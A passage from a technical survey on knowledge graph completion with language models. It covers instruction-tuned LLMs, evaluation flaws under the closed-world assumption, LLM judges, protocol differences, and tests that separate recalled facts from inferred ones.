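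Instruction tuning means continuing to train an LLM on pairs of prompts and desired replies, which here are made from the graph's training triples. Adjusting billions of parameters takes a lot of memory, so Yao and colleagues used two techniques that need less.

For Meta's LLaMA, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some of the weight matrices:

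W′ = W + BA

B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one. A square matrix W with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they have 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. ChatGLM-6B, a Chinese-English model with 6 billion parameters, was tuned with P-tuning v2, which also freezes the network but trains extra vectors placed in front of the input at every layer. PKGC's soft prompts are similar but are added only at the input layer.

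The rule for marking free-text replies differed by task. For the full classification tests, a program counted a reply as correct if the triple was true and the reply contained "yes", or if the triple was false and the reply contained a negative word such as "no" or "not". Yao and colleagues marked a smaller classification test by hand. In link prediction, a reply counted as correct if it contained the words of the expected answer. Each question has one reply rather than a ranked list, so Hits@1 is the only ranking measure available.

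KG-LLaMA2-13B classified triples more accurately than KG-BERT, scoring 96.6% on WN11 and 90.7% on FB13. On FB13, however, the tuned models built on the first LLaMA scored 89.2% and 90.2%, slightly below KG-BERT's 90.4%. The next table gives Hits@1 for the other two tasks, on the full test sets and on a random sample of 100 YAGO3-10 facts. Yao and colleagues drew the sample because they had limited access to GPT-4.

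| Model | WN18RR, entities | YAGO3-10, entities | 100 facts, entities | YAGO3-10, relations | 100 facts, relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, untuned | 8.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 13 |
| KG-ChatGLM-6B | 16.1 | 4.6 | 11 | 56.6 | 58 |
| KG-LLaMA-7B | 24.2 | 7.8 | 16 | 70.3 | 71 |
| KG-LLaMA-13B | 25.6 | 8.7 | 13 | 69.7 | 64 |
| KG-LLaMA2-13B | 26.8 | 9.5 | 16 | not given | not given |
| ChatGPT, only prompted | not given | not given | 22 | not given | 39 |
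| GPT-4, only prompted | not given | not given | 24 | not given | 56 |

These scores are without the neighbouring entities that Yao and colleagues added to the prompt in a further experiment.

### How much weight the KG-LLM results can bear

Untuned LLaMA-7B scored 21.1% on WN11 and 9.1% on FB13, and LLaMA-13B scored 28.1% and 17.6%. Random yes-or-no answers would score about 50%, so scores this low mean that most replies gave no yes-or-no answer. If LLaMA-7B's yes-or-no answers were random guesses, its 9.1% on FB13 would mean that only about 18% of its replies gave a usable answer. Asked whether Everett T Moore was a librarian, LLaMA-7B replied that it was wondering whether anyone could tell it if this was true, and LLaMA-13B wrote that it was a librarian at a school of that name.

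Marking 100 FB13 replies by hand gave the untuned models 14% and 16%, so the program's keyword search doesn't explain their low scores. During tuning, LLaMA learned to answer in the required form, and it may also have learned facts or learned to use facts it already had. We can't tell how much each contributed to the rise from 21.1% to 95.5%. ChatGPT, which already follows instructions, got 90 of the same 100 FB13 questions right without any tuning. GPT-4 and KG-LLaMA-13B each got 94.

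Refusals complicate the comparison further. GPT-4's reply to the question about Moore was that it could not verify personal information about people who are not public figures. The expected answer was "true", which the refusal did not give. If the triple had been false, the keyword rule would have accepted the same reply because it contains a negative word. Yao and colleagues do not say how they counted refusals when they marked answers by hand.

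The link prediction rule is also sometimes lenient. One question was the unfinished sentence "Josip Škorić has gender", with "male" as the expected answer. GPT-4 replied that Josip Škorić is a male name. The reply contains the right word, but it describes the name, so GPT-4 may have had no information about the man.

The rule is probably too strict on questions with several right answers, because Yao and colleagues describe no step like filtered ranking to avoid penalizing a model for naming another correct answer. This may be one reason the entity scores on YAGO3-10 are so low, and why KGT5's score fell there from 36.8 to 4.8. A similar problem may have lowered GPT-4's relation score. YAGO3-10 links footballers to clubs through both "plays for" and "is affiliated to", and a model that has seen the training triples can learn which label is more common, while a prompted model has to guess.

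The samples of 100 are also small. GPT-4's 24% is compatible with a true rate from about 17% to 33%, and KG-LLaMA-7B's 16% with one from about 10% to 24%. If the two models were equally good, a gap of eight points would appear about one time in six. The relation result, 71% against 56%, is less likely to be due to chance, but the larger KG-LLaMA-13B got only 64%. For entities, the sample was also easier than the full test. The tuned models scored 1.5 to 2.5 times as high on the 100 facts as on all 5,000, so GPT-4 would probably have scored well below 24% on the full set.

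A final weakness is that, for link prediction, Yao and colleagues compare KG-LLM only with other language models and leave out SimKGC. On WN18RR, KG-LLaMA2-13B scores 26.8, well below RotatE's 42.8, SimKGC's 58.7 and the 48.7 that Saxena and colleagues reported for KGT5. On YAGO3-10 it scores 9.5, against 47.6 for ComplEx. Differences in scoring methods make the gaps uncertain, but on WN18RR, where most questions have few right answers, the gaps are too large for scoring alone to explain. The KG-LLM results are good evidence that a tuned LLM can judge a finished triple and name a relation, but they offer little evidence that it can find a missing entity better than older and far smaller models.

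### Prompting alone, from GPT-3 to the models of 2026

An LLM that needs no tuning would be even more convenient. Xie and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models and ChatGPT without tuning on FB15k-237. The GPT-3 prompt contained a task description, the 100 entities that a keyword search ranked as most relevant, and the five most similar solved examples. They gave ChatGPT only a few examples and the question, and tested it on just 224 facts, chosen to cover every relation in the test set. ChatGPT did somewhat better than the best GPT-3 model. Both did much better on questions with one right answer than on those with several, which Xie and colleagues acknowledge the usual measures handle poorly.

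On ATOMIC2020, a graph of everyday cause and effect, ChatGPT's answers were also often reasonable but worded very differently from the expected ones, so they scored low in an automatic comparison.

These GPT models, like the GPT-4 that Yao and colleagues used, date from 2022 and 2023. The strongest LLMs of late 2026 are much more capable, so the older models' scores on FB15k-237 and YAGO3-10 are almost no guide to how well they would do. The newer tests of plain prompting use small graphs, small models or a different task.

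Baci and colleagues, who tested their learned prompts on small graphs of countries, also used the LLM's confident predictions as extra training triples for embedding models. This raised DistMult's MRR from 0.283 to 0.670 on the hardest of the three Countries graphs, but lowered ComplEx's MRR from 0.243 to 0.196 on the second-hardest.

Their work also shows an LLM filling in a number, which no ranking of entities can do. When asked for Gabon's economic output per person, the LLM gave $7,225, while the recorded value is $7,413. The prompt included Gabon's total output and its population, and dividing one by the other gives about $7,221. The answer therefore came mostly from arithmetic on facts already in the graph, which is a good way to complete it.

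GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, did only moderately well when it answered questions about a graph from memory. *Efficient Multi-Hop Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs via LLM Planning* (2025) reports a hit rate of 0.56 and an F1 of 0.28 on questions that a single triple answers. F1 also penalises wrong and missing names. For many questions, none of the model's 50 best candidates was right.

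A shared task in 2026 came closer to link prediction. Systems received a subject and one of six relations and had to write every correct object from memory, without tuning and with at most 32 billion parameters. The correct answer could be an empty list. In *REAP*, Bui, Do and Nguyen (2026) first put the questions directly to three open models from 2024 and early 2025. The F1 scores, averaged over 475 questions, were 0.38 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.42 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.43 for Mistral-Small-24B.

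They then wrote a procedure for each relation and moved answer formatting into a separate step. For borders, the model goes through the country's eastern, western, southern and northern sides in turn. For awards, it answers six prompts, most covering different periods. Mistral-Small-24B's score rose from 0.43 to 0.65 with the same weights. Without step-by-step reasoning, its score on borders dropped from 0.98 to 0.27. As with LLaMA on the yes/no questions, a low score from a bare prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks the facts.

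The gains also had limits that depended on the relation. These are the F1 scores of the full system on the official test.

| Relation | F1 |
|---|---|
| Countries that share a land border | 0.95 |
| Area of a place | 0.77 |
| Stock exchange where a company trades | 0.73 |
| City where a person died | 0.53 |
| Winners of an award | 0.37 |
| Capacity of a venue | 0.23 |

Borders are few and widely written about, but little text gives the capacity of a local stadium, and the model often answered with the capacity of a larger venue with a similar name. Bui and colleagues accepted any known alias of a name and any number within 5% of the right one, so marking problems affect these scores less than KG-LLM's.

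In the broadest recent test, reported in *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, to write down everything they knew about 500 subjects from Wikipedia, as triples. They ran the test in September and October 2026 and used another LLM to compare the output with facts extracted from Wikipedia and up to 20 web pages per subject. GPT-5.4 covered 26.4% of the reference facts and Gemini 3.1 Pro 25.0%. No model exceeded 35%.

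Part of the shortfall comes from how few facts the models wrote. The reference held about 110 facts per subject, while the prompt gave 5 or 10 as possibly enough for an obscure subject. When Giordano and Razniewski raised Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning effort from low to high, the number of subjects for which it wrote nothing fell from 90 to 15, and its coverage rose from 17.2% to 30.6%. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, and Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training made it withhold answers. This would matter for graphs such as FB13, which consist of facts about people.

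A knowledge graph also has a fixed set of relations, and GPT-5.4 did worse when limited to such a set. Its F1 was 0.37 when it could choose relations freely, but about 0.21 when it had to use a list from Schema.org, a vocabulary for describing web content. With that list, 83.9% of its triples were correct, but they covered only 11.7% of the reference facts.

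## Scoring predictions when the graph itself is incomplete

In an example from Lv and colleagues, a language-model method answers the question (England, contains, ?) by ranking Lancashire, Suffolk and Sunderland at the top and Pontefract 14th. All four are in England, but only Pontefract is listed as an answer in the graph. Standard scoring therefore counts the first three as errors, gives the model 1/14, or about 0.07, for the question, and records a miss for both Hits@1 and Hits@10.

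Filtered ranking does not help with correct answers that the graph does not list. Researchers accept the closed-world assumption, which treats missing triples as false, because it lets them build test sets without annotators by holding back some triples. Under the open-world assumption a missing triple is unknown, so somebody has to check a prediction such as "Suffolk is in England" before it can be scored.

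The closed-world rule lowers language models' scores more than embedding models' scores, because language models can use knowledge from general text to rank more true but unlisted answers above the listed one. Alam, van Harmelen and Acosta (2023), in *Towards Semantically Enriched Embeddings for Knowledge Graph Completion*, give this as a reason why language-model methods score lower than embedding models on measures such as Hits@k. The rule is still standard practice. *HyGRAIL* (2026), which proposes scientific hypotheses as new links in a graph, labels a sample of unlinked pairs as false for its evaluation, but warns that an unrecorded link may well be true.

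### How far a right answer can fall

Embedding models also lose points for correct answers that are missing from the graph. Moon, Kang and Ko (2026), in *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion*, trained ComplEx on YAGO3-10 and gave it the question (?, isLocatedIn, Quebec), where the test expects the town of Rosemère. ComplEx ranked Rosemère 146th. The filter removed 137 places that the graph lists in Quebec, which moved Rosemère up to 9th. Of the eight places still above it, seven were also in Quebec, but the graph didn't list them there. Without them Rosemère would rank 2nd, and its reciprocal rank would be 0.5 instead of 0.11.

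Yang, Lin and Zhang (2022), in *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption*, found a similar case in FB15k-237. When asked which sports the 1956 Summer Olympics included, the model BetaE ranked both test answers, swimming and sailing, 5th after filtering, for an MRR of 0.20. The four sports ranked above them, water polo, boxing, dressage and show jumping, were all part of those Games. Adding the missing sports from the model's first 30 answers to the answer list raised the MRR on this question to 0.82.

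These are hand-picked cases, and the average effect is harder to measure because no large graph is complete. Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues estimated part of it by training four embedding models on a random tenth of each of two large Freebase extracts. When they filtered the same rankings with the whole extract instead of the tenth, MRR rose by 4 to 7% in relative terms. The full effect is larger, since the whole extracts also lack many facts.

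### Asking people whether the top answer is true

Lv and colleagues had people check only each model's first choices, and called the share that were true CR@1, the open-world counterpart of Hits@1. Checking every candidate would be impractical, since 10,000 entities and 10,000 test triples could require 200 million judgements.

They drew 200 triples at random from the test set, hid one entity in each and filled the gap with each model's top prediction. They then pooled the completed triples from all the models and shuffled them, so the annotators could not tell which model had produced which. Three college students judged every triple and discussed any disagreements until they reached a common verdict.

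| Model | Wiki27K Hits@1 | Wiki27K CR@1 | FB15K-237-N Hits@1 | FB15K-237-N CR@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvE | 16.4 | 21.5 | 19.2 | 48.5 |
| RotatE | 12.3 | 30.5 | 17.7 | 53.0 |
| TuckER | 18.3 | 33.0 | 22.8 | 51.0 |
| KG-BERT | 11.9 | 35.5 | 13.9 | 47.5 |
| Kim and colleagues, three tasks | 13.8 | 38.0 | 15.5 | 52.5 |
| PKGC with definitions | 23.0 | 47.5 | 26.1 | 62.5 |

On Wiki27K, KG-BERT trails TuckER by 6.4 points on Hits@1 but leads it by 2.5 points on CR@1. That lead is only 71 correct answers against 66 on 200 triples, which could easily be due to chance, so it is safer to treat the two models as about equal. On FB15K-237-N, KG-BERT remains slightly behind. PKGC with definitions leads TuckER by 14.5 points on Wiki27K, which is too large a gap to attribute to sampling.

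Lv and colleagues report that, on average, over 30% of the top answers the standard test marked wrong were true. A rough split of the published scores by model type puts the share on Wiki27K at about 12% for embedding models and 30% for language models. On FB15K-237-N, an extract of Freebase, the shares were about 36% and 45%. The closed-world rule therefore penalised language models more, although it also penalised embedding models considerably on FB15K-237-N.

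The relations with the most mislabelled answers were mostly those that allow many answers in at least one direction, such as country, nationality, profession and "contains". A graph can easily record a person's single birthplace but is unlikely to list every town in England.

The test favours the language models in one way, because to save time they only reordered a shortlist from TuckER, which had 30 candidates in PKGC's best setting. The results are good evidence that a language model picks a true answer from a plausible list more often than TuckER does, but weaker evidence that it could find the answer on its own among 27,000 entities. CR@1 also takes a lot of work to reuse, because people have to judge the new first choices that each new model makes.

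Triple classification suffers much less, because only about 5% of the supposedly false triples are true. A random replacement rarely produces a fact, whereas a model's first choice is the most plausible of thousands of candidates. The gap may close when researchers make the negatives harder. Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues built false triples from the entities that an embedding model ranked highest, keeping only those of the right type that gave a triple absent from the dataset. Accuracy on these was about 60%, compared with 80 to 95% when the replacement had the wrong type. Much of the drop reflects a more difficult task, since a person is harder to tell from another person than from a film. But some of the highly ranked "false" triples are probably true, and a model that accepts them is marked wrong.

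### Why a much better model may score only slightly higher

Yang and colleagues worked out how missing facts affect the usual measures. They assume that a question has N true answers outside the training data, each missing from the test set with probability β. The model identifies each true answer with probability ℓ, which they call the model's strength, and puts all the answers it identifies at the top of its list in random order.

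The filter removes the other listed answers, so a listed answer that the model recognises competes only with recognised answers that the graph lacks. If there are m of those, the listed answer is equally likely to land at any rank from 1 to m + 1. Averaging 1/rank over all the possibilities gives approximately

MRR ≈ [ln ℓ + ln β + ln(N + 2) + 0.577] / [β(N + 1)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. The model's strength enters only through its logarithm, so going from 10% to 20% of the true answers adds as much to the score as going from 40% to 80%. The table applies their formulas to a question with 43 answers, 35% of them missing.

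| Share of true answers recognised | MRR | Hits@1 | Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.148 | 6.5% | 35% |
| 70% | 0.193 | 6.5% | 60% |
| 100% | 0.217 | 6.5% | 65% |

A perfect model gets an MRR of 0.217, and its Hits@1 is no better than that of a model that misses two thirds of the answers. About 15 of the 43 answers are missing from the graph, and the perfect model gives them all the same score as the listed one, so the listed one comes first only about one time in 16. The weaker model often misses the listed answer, but it also ranks fewer competing answers above it, and the two effects cancel. Hits@10 still counts the listed answer when nine others rank above it, so it separates the first two models well but changes less after that.

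The flattening lets a stronger model score lower in two ways. The first is chance. When two models' expected scores are nearly equal, which facts happen to be missing can reverse their ranking. In the table's setting, with ℓ at 0.7, Yang and colleagues calculate that keeping the risk of a reversal at 5% takes at least 1,140 test questions when the models differ in strength by 0.05, and 28,500 when they differ by 0.01.

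Adding more questions does not fix the second problem, which arises when the missing facts are the ones a model is good at. The formula then uses the recognition rate for missing answers in place of ℓ, and multiplies the result by the ratio of the rate for listed answers to the rate for missing ones. In an invented example, an embedding model recognises 70% of the listed answers and 40% of the missing ones, while a language model recognises 65% and 80%. The language model recognises more of the answers overall (70% against 60%), but its expected MRR is 0.16, against 0.27 for the embedding model. The human-checked results suggest that real language models are affected in the same way, but less severely.

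To test the theory, Yang and colleagues needed a graph with nothing missing, so they generated family trees with 6,004 people and used a logic program to derive all 192,532 facts. They trained 18 versions of four models and scored them against both the full set of test facts and a thinned one. Scores on the thinned set levelled off as scores on the full set rose. When a quarter of the facts were removed, several versions of one model beat a rival on the full test and lost to it on the thinned one. But family trees follow strict rules, and real models do not rank the answers they get right in random order. The size of the effect on Wikidata or Freebase is therefore uncertain, though its direction agrees with the Quebec and Olympics examples.

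A measure that depends less on the top of the list would partly solve this problem. Yang and colleagues suggest reporting 1/log₂(rank + 1) next to MRR. Pontefract, in 14th place, would score 0.26 instead of 0.07. But this measure also shrinks the difference between first and second place, which is the difference that matters most when adding facts automatically.

Moon and colleagues propose PROBE, a measure with adjustable strictness. It scores each rank as 1/rank^α, rescales the result so that last place earns 0, and can give extra weight to rarely mentioned entities. On the family-tree graph, it ranked ten versions of RotatE and ComplEx closer to their true order than Hits@k or the measures of Yang and colleagues did. But the choice of α can change which model scores best, so a researcher who chooses it after seeing the results could make a preferred model come first. On WN18RR, the embedding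 model HousE came last of six at α = 1, the strictness of MRR, and first at α = −1.

### Language models as judges

Human checking is slow, and LLMs can now do some of it. *BLADE* (Shihab, Tamanna and colleagues, 2026) gave three LLMs (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 4,000 triples that were absent from five graphs. For each triple, the LLMs received descriptions of the entities and the relation and at most three text excerpts, fixed in advance. They could not browse the web, and they had to answer "uncertain" if the excerpts did not settle the question. A triple received a verdict only if all three LLMs agreed with high confidence and cited evidence.

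On 20,622 CoDEx-M triples that people had already labelled, this panel reached a verdict for 67%, and about 95% of those verdicts were correct. It accepted about 5% of the false triples that it ruled on, which matters a great deal when few candidates are true. The last column below corrects for the panel's errors, assuming that the panel errs equally often on the new triples.

| Source of the candidates | Verdicts | Judged true | True after correction |
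|---|---|---|---|
| Random entities of the right type | 575 | 5% | about 0% |
| Top picks of RotatE alone | 530 | 16% | about 12% |
| Top picks of BLADE alone | 555 | 24% | about 21% |
| Triples on which the two models disagreed most | 556 | 20% | about 16% |

BLADE is an embedding model trained with the help of an LLM's plausibility scores. Even after the correction, the top picks of both models contain many more true facts than random candidates do, so the standard test would have marked a good number of correct answers wrong. Shihab and colleagues note that the figures do not measure the share of true facts among all missing triples, and they describe the labels as a consensus of LLMs, not verified truth.

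The panel gave no verdict on 45% of the candidates. This kind of evidence rule favours facts that somebody has written down in one place. According to *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026), most facts of the kind Freebase stores never appear with both entities in a single passage. An evaluation based on short excerpts will tend to leave out the obscure facts that a graph is most likely to lack.

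### Protocol differences that change the score

Two papers can report the same measure on graphs with nearly the same name and still not be comparable, because their test details differ. Each row shows how one such choice changes a score. The ConvKB scores are published, and the other examples are invented.

| Choice | Example | One way | The other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | One question has nine listed answers, each ranked 10th; another has one, ranked 1st | Per triple: MRR 0.19 | Per question: MRR 0.55 |
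| Candidates | The right answer is 100th among 14,541 entities | All entities: 0.01 | 1,000 random entities: typically 8th, or 0.125 |
| Tied scores | ConvKB on FB15k-237 | Right answer first: MRR 0.407 | Random order: MRR 0.243 |
| Matching names | A model writes "Apple" for "Apple Inc." | Exact match: wrong | Known aliases: right |

Averaging per triple gives a question with nine answers nine times the weight of a question with one. Averaging per relation is a further option, and Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues found that it raised the MRR of all four of their models by 0.02 to 0.04 on one Freebase extract. The direction of the question matters more. On the same extract, RotatE reached 0.90 when predicting tails but 0.58 when predicting heads, so a paper that tests only tails can report a far higher number. (The two should average to the overall score in the same table, 0.80, but they average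 to 0.74, so at least one of the figures is off.)

If a model ranks 99 entities above the right answer, a random sample of 1,000 candidates will include only about seven of them. Sampling therefore inflates every model's score, and it can also change which model comes first, as Yang and colleagues note, citing earlier work on recommender systems.

How an evaluation ranks tied candidates can change which model looks best. *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (Sun, Vashishth and colleagues, 2019) found that ConvKB, a neural scoring model, gave 8,520 of the 14,541 candidates for one question exactly the same score as the right answer. One step in ConvKB replaces negative numbers with zero, which turned 87% of the numbers at that step into zeros and made many different triples indistinguishable. ConvKB's published evaluation placed the right answer first among ties, which gave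 an MRR of 0.407. The MRR fell to 0.243 with ties in random order and 0.130 with the right answer last. The older ConvE scored 0.324 under all three rules, so ConvKB beat it only under the first. *MLMLM* (2020), an early link predictor built on a language model, used random order even though it produced few ties. An LLM that rates candidates from 1 to 10 would produce thousands of ties.

Differences in naming cause trouble only for models that generate their answers as text. Exact matching marks a correct answer wrong if its wording differs from the reference, so *Beyond Explicit Edges* (2026), on question answering over graphs, has an LLM compare the meanings instead. The LLM judge makes errors of its own, and scores from a lenient judge are not comparable with exact-match scores.

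Test graphs also differ in which easy questions they include. Removing inverse relations, as in WN18RR and FB15k-237, does not remove all the easy questions. Freebase stores facts with several participants, such as an actor, a role and a film, through an unnamed intermediate node. FB15k-237 replaces that node with direct links between the participants, which are easier to predict. In the large Freebase extract built the same way, Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues found that RotatE's MRR was 0.92 on such links and 0.76 on ordinary ones. Lv and colleagues dropped these relations to make FB15K-237-N, where TuckER's MRR was 0.312, compared with the 0.358 usually reported for FB15k-237.

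All of these tests also simplify the task by asking only questions that have an answer. For example, they never ask where a living person died. Someone completing a real graph must first decide whether a relation applies to an entity at all. Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues tested that step separately by giving models an entity and having them rank the relations it should have. RotatE, the best of the four models, reached an MRR of 0.40, half its link prediction score on the same data.

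## Testing whether a model recalls a fact or infers it

The test graphs come from Freebase, Wikidata and WordNet, and their facts also appear in encyclopedias, news articles and dictionaries, the kinds of text language models train on. When a language model fills a gap correctly, it may have inferred the answer from the other triples or seen it during pretraining. An embedding model can only infer the answer, because it learns from the training triples alone.

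Sakai, Kamigaito and colleagues (2023) tried to separate recall from inference in *Does Pre-trained Language Model Actually Infer Unseen Links in Knowledge Graph Completion?* In *未知の知識に対する事前学習済み言語モデルが持つ推論能力の調査* (2025), a short Japanese account of a longer version of the study, they give an example from Star Wars. If a graph records that Darth Vader is Leia Organa's father and that she is Kylo Ren's mother, a model can infer that Vader is Ren's grandfather. But a model pretrained on a sentence calling Vader his grandfather doesn't need to infer it. They call leakage from the pretraining text direct if the text contains the test set itself, and indirect if it contains the material behind the test set or other text that helps with the answers. Deleting copies of the test set from the pretraining text would stop only direct leakage.

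If a fact is well documented, the owner of a graph may not care whether the model recalled or inferred it, as long as the answer is true. The difference matters for facts that no text records, such as who reports to whom in a private company, or a link between a gene and a disease that nobody has published. A model that scores well by recall may be useless for these facts, which most need inference because a program could extract the others from text.

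### Renaming everything in the graph

Sakai and colleagues changed the text of each graph but kept its links. An embedding model's scores would stay the same because it ignores names. A language model, however, can no longer use what it remembers about the original names. The table shows their changes applied to an invented example, in which the graph contains (Steve Jobs, founded, Apple Inc.) and describes Apple as "a company founded by Steve Jobs".

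| Version | The triple becomes | Apple's description becomes | What pretraining can still contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Steve Jobs, founded, Apple Inc. | a company founded by Steve Jobs | Remembered facts and reading skill |
| Names shuffled among entities | Lake Geneva, founded, Microsoft | a company founded by Lake Geneva | Reading skill |
| Names replaced by random strings | tloas, founded, ensfu | a company founded by tloas | Reading skill |
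| Names and descriptions shuffled | Lake Geneva, founded, Microsoft | a company founded by Bill Gates | Reading skill, but the text misleads |
| Everything replaced by random strings | tloas, ougdr, ensfu | rwl oatsde nhi | Almost nothing |

In the second and third versions, a program also replaces every entity name inside the descriptions, so the text still agrees with the graph. In the fourth, each description moves unchanged with its original name, so it contradicts the links. The random strings match the letter frequencies of the graph's names.

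Relations needed more care to shuffle because a graph has so few of them. Johann Bernoulli was born in Basel and died there, so swapping "was born in" with "died in" would leave both triples true. The shuffling program therefore excludes swaps between relations that link the same pair of entities.

Sakai and colleagues made 12 altered versions of each graph by applying the changes to entities, relations and descriptions, separately and together. They trained each method on every version twice, once from pretrained weights and once from random ones. If pretrained weights still help on a renamed graph, the help must come from something other than remembered facts.

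The four methods tested were SimKGC, KGT5, GenKGC and kNN-KGE. SimKGC compares a vector for the question with a vector for each candidate, while KGT5 and GenKGC write out the answer's name. kNN-KGE gives every entity its own token in the language model's vocabulary. It first learns these tokens from the entity descriptions, then predicts which token fills the gap in a triple. All four ran on WN18RR and FB15k-237. Only SimKGC ran on Wikidata5M, for a single pass through the training data. kNN-KGE needed too much computing power, and KGT5 and GenKGC produced no scores there.

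### What the renamed graphs showed

On the original graphs, every method had a higher Hits@10 with pretrained weights than with random ones. Scores fell when the entities were renamed, which fits the idea that some of the advantage came from memory. Pretraining often still helped when the descriptions were readable and agreed with the graph, which Sakai and colleagues attributed to a general ability to read text. When they scrambled both names and descriptions, random weights did as well as pretrained ones or better. Pretraining thus helped mainly by making the text usable and gave little help in reasoning over the links themselves.

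Without pretrained knowledge, the methods did no better than TransE and sometimes worse. The paper shows these scores mostly as bar charts without exact values, but it reports a Hits@10 of 42.6% for kNN-KGE on WN18RR with all the text scrambled. TransE usually scores about 50% on WN18RR. kNN-KGE probably still did this well on scrambled text because it has a separate token for each entity, which can work like a row in an embedding model's table. Trial runs with different random seeds varied by about two points, so small gaps between the bars mean little.

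Memory mattered most on Wikidata5M. An outlier test found a significant gap between models starting from pretrained and random weights only when the entity names and descriptions were unchanged. This is plausible, since Wikidata5M takes its descriptions from Wikipedia, on which BERT also trained. Training for only one pass through the data puts a model with random starting weights at a disadvantage, but this was also true on the renamed versions, so it does not explain why the gap was large only on the original.

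Pretraining could even harm the generators. On WN18RR with renamed entities, KGT5 barely learned when started from pretrained weights, however long it trained, but it did learn from random ones. GenKGC also learned better from random weights. Sakai and colleagues suggest that the old relationships stored in the network interfere with learning new ones. For example, a network that has learned to continue "Steve Jobs founded" with "Apple" would have to unlearn that. Random strings are also harder for a generator because it has to spell out the answer, and a network trained on real language gives a string such as "ensfu" a very low probability. SimKGC only has to place the string's vector near the vector of the right question.

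The KGT5 result may be partly due to the software. Sakai and colleagues used LambdaKG with its default settings, and the KGT5 scores reported for LambdaKG are far below those in the original paper. The failure also concerns a variant of KGT5, since the original starts from random weights.

Renaming the relations hardly changed any score. A model can relearn 11 relation names far more easily than 40,943 entity names. Sakai and colleagues also found that more than half of the entities in WN18RR, and about 12% of those in FB15k-237, occur with only one relation, so a model can often guess the missing entity without using the relation. They conclude that the field needs a test set focused on relations.

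Renaming entities removes not only remembered answers but also the background knowledge that names provide, such as that Sydney is a city, which helps a model infer new facts. Shuffled names can also mislead the model, for example by giving Sydney the name of a film. Random strings avoid this problem but carry no meaning. The drop in score after renaming is therefore better read as an upper limit on how much of the score came from remembered answers.

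The same problem affects a smaller test of two untuned LLMs from 2023, Vicuna-13B and Llama2-13B. For each question, the prompt listed 100 candidates from a keyword search and five similar triples, and the LLM gave ten answers, so guessing would succeed at most 10% of the time. Scores were high on the original graphs, fell sharply when the entities were renamed, and changed little when only the descriptions were changed. Sakai and colleagues conclude that the LLMs relied on pretrained knowledge. This is fair for untuned models, but five triples give almost no information about a renamed graph, so a person would fail too. The test does not show whether an LLM could infer the answer if the prompt contained the triples that imply it.

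### Answers already in the description

A model can answer some test questions without recalling or inferring anything, because the description of the entity in the question contains the answer's name. Sakai and colleagues counted how often this happens.

| Graph | Test facts with the answer in the description |
|---|---|
| WN18RR | 15.3% |
| FB15k-237 | 4.5% |
| Wikidata5M | 4.6% |

The order fits the results of text-based methods, which have their largest lead over embedding models on WN18RR. But this kind of leakage cannot explain the whole lead. SimKGC's Hits@10 on WN18RR was 22.9 points above RotatE's, and leaked questions would account for only about 15 of those points even if SimKGC answered all of them and RotatE none. The count is only a rough guide to how many questions are easy, because it misses definitions that give the answer in other words and may include short names that appear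 in a description by chance.

Sakai and colleagues go further and recommend that evaluations use neither descriptions nor pretrained weights, since both let a model draw on information from outside the graph. This would cleanly test inference from links, but it would also remove the main reason for using a language model. Text is the only information available about a new entity that has no links yet, so people who maintain a graph should not ignore it. Reporting scores separately for leaked and unleaked questions would be more useful, and it takes only a string search to tell them apart.

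### Facts that Wikipedia mentions often

Lv and colleagues had estimated how often each fact appeared in a model's pretraining text. For every test triple in FB15K-237-N, they counted the Wikipedia sentences that name both entities. They sorted the triples into five groups, from no such sentences to more than ten, and measured triple-classification accuracy in each group. They used a version of PKGC built on BERT-Large because BERT's pretraining text was mostly Wikipedia.

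PKGC's accuracy rose with the number of sentences, while that of ConvE and TuckER stayed level or fell slightly. ConvE and TuckER were not trained on Wikipedia, so the rise is good evidence that PKGC benefits from facts in its training text. But PKGC also beat both on triples with no such sentence, which Lv and colleagues take as a sign that it can combine knowledge from text with the graph to infer new facts.

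That second conclusion is weaker than the first. A Wikipedia article usually names its subject once and then writes "he" or "she", so BERT has read many facts without seeing both names in one sentence. The test set also contains false triples, made by replacing an entity, and most of their entity pairs presumably never share a sentence. The group of triples with no shared sentence may therefore be mostly false ones, on which a model can do well by rejecting combinations that make no sense. Lv and colleagues call the experiment approximate.

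### Facts newer than the model

A model cannot remember what happened after its training text was collected, so recent facts can be used to test it without changing names or descriptions. Zhao, Conia and colleagues (2025) built such a test for *AgREE*, a system in which an LLM searches Wikipedia and the web before it answers. They collected 3,664 triples about 332 Wikidata entities with start dates between January and May 2025, mostly in categories such as films, television series and music albums. The LLM, DeepSeek-V3, had a training cutoff of July 2024.

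| Method | Wikidata5M Hits@1 | New entities Hits@1 | New entities Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimKGC | 59.7 | 14.8 | 20.4 |
| KGT5 with neighbouring triples and descriptions | 62.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ReAct, the same LLM with Wikipedia search | not given | 30.2 | 30.2 |
| AgREE | 67.2 | 45.2 | 75.5 |

SimKGC lost three quarters of its Hits@1 on entities from 2025, which appeared in neither its training graph nor BERT's pretraining text. It had kept a Hits@1 of about 61 on the inductive split of Wikidata5M, whose entities were also absent from the training graph but were old enough to have been covered in BERT's pretraining text. Some of the drop therefore probably occurred because SimKGC could no longer use facts that BERT had memorized.

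It is hard to say how much, because the two tests also differ in other ways. The inductive split has few candidates, and the new test has its own mix of relations and subjects. Even so, KGT5's score of zero is odd. Many questions about new entities are easy, such as identifying a television series as a television series, so a model that misses all of them even in its top ten answers may be formatting its answers wrongly.

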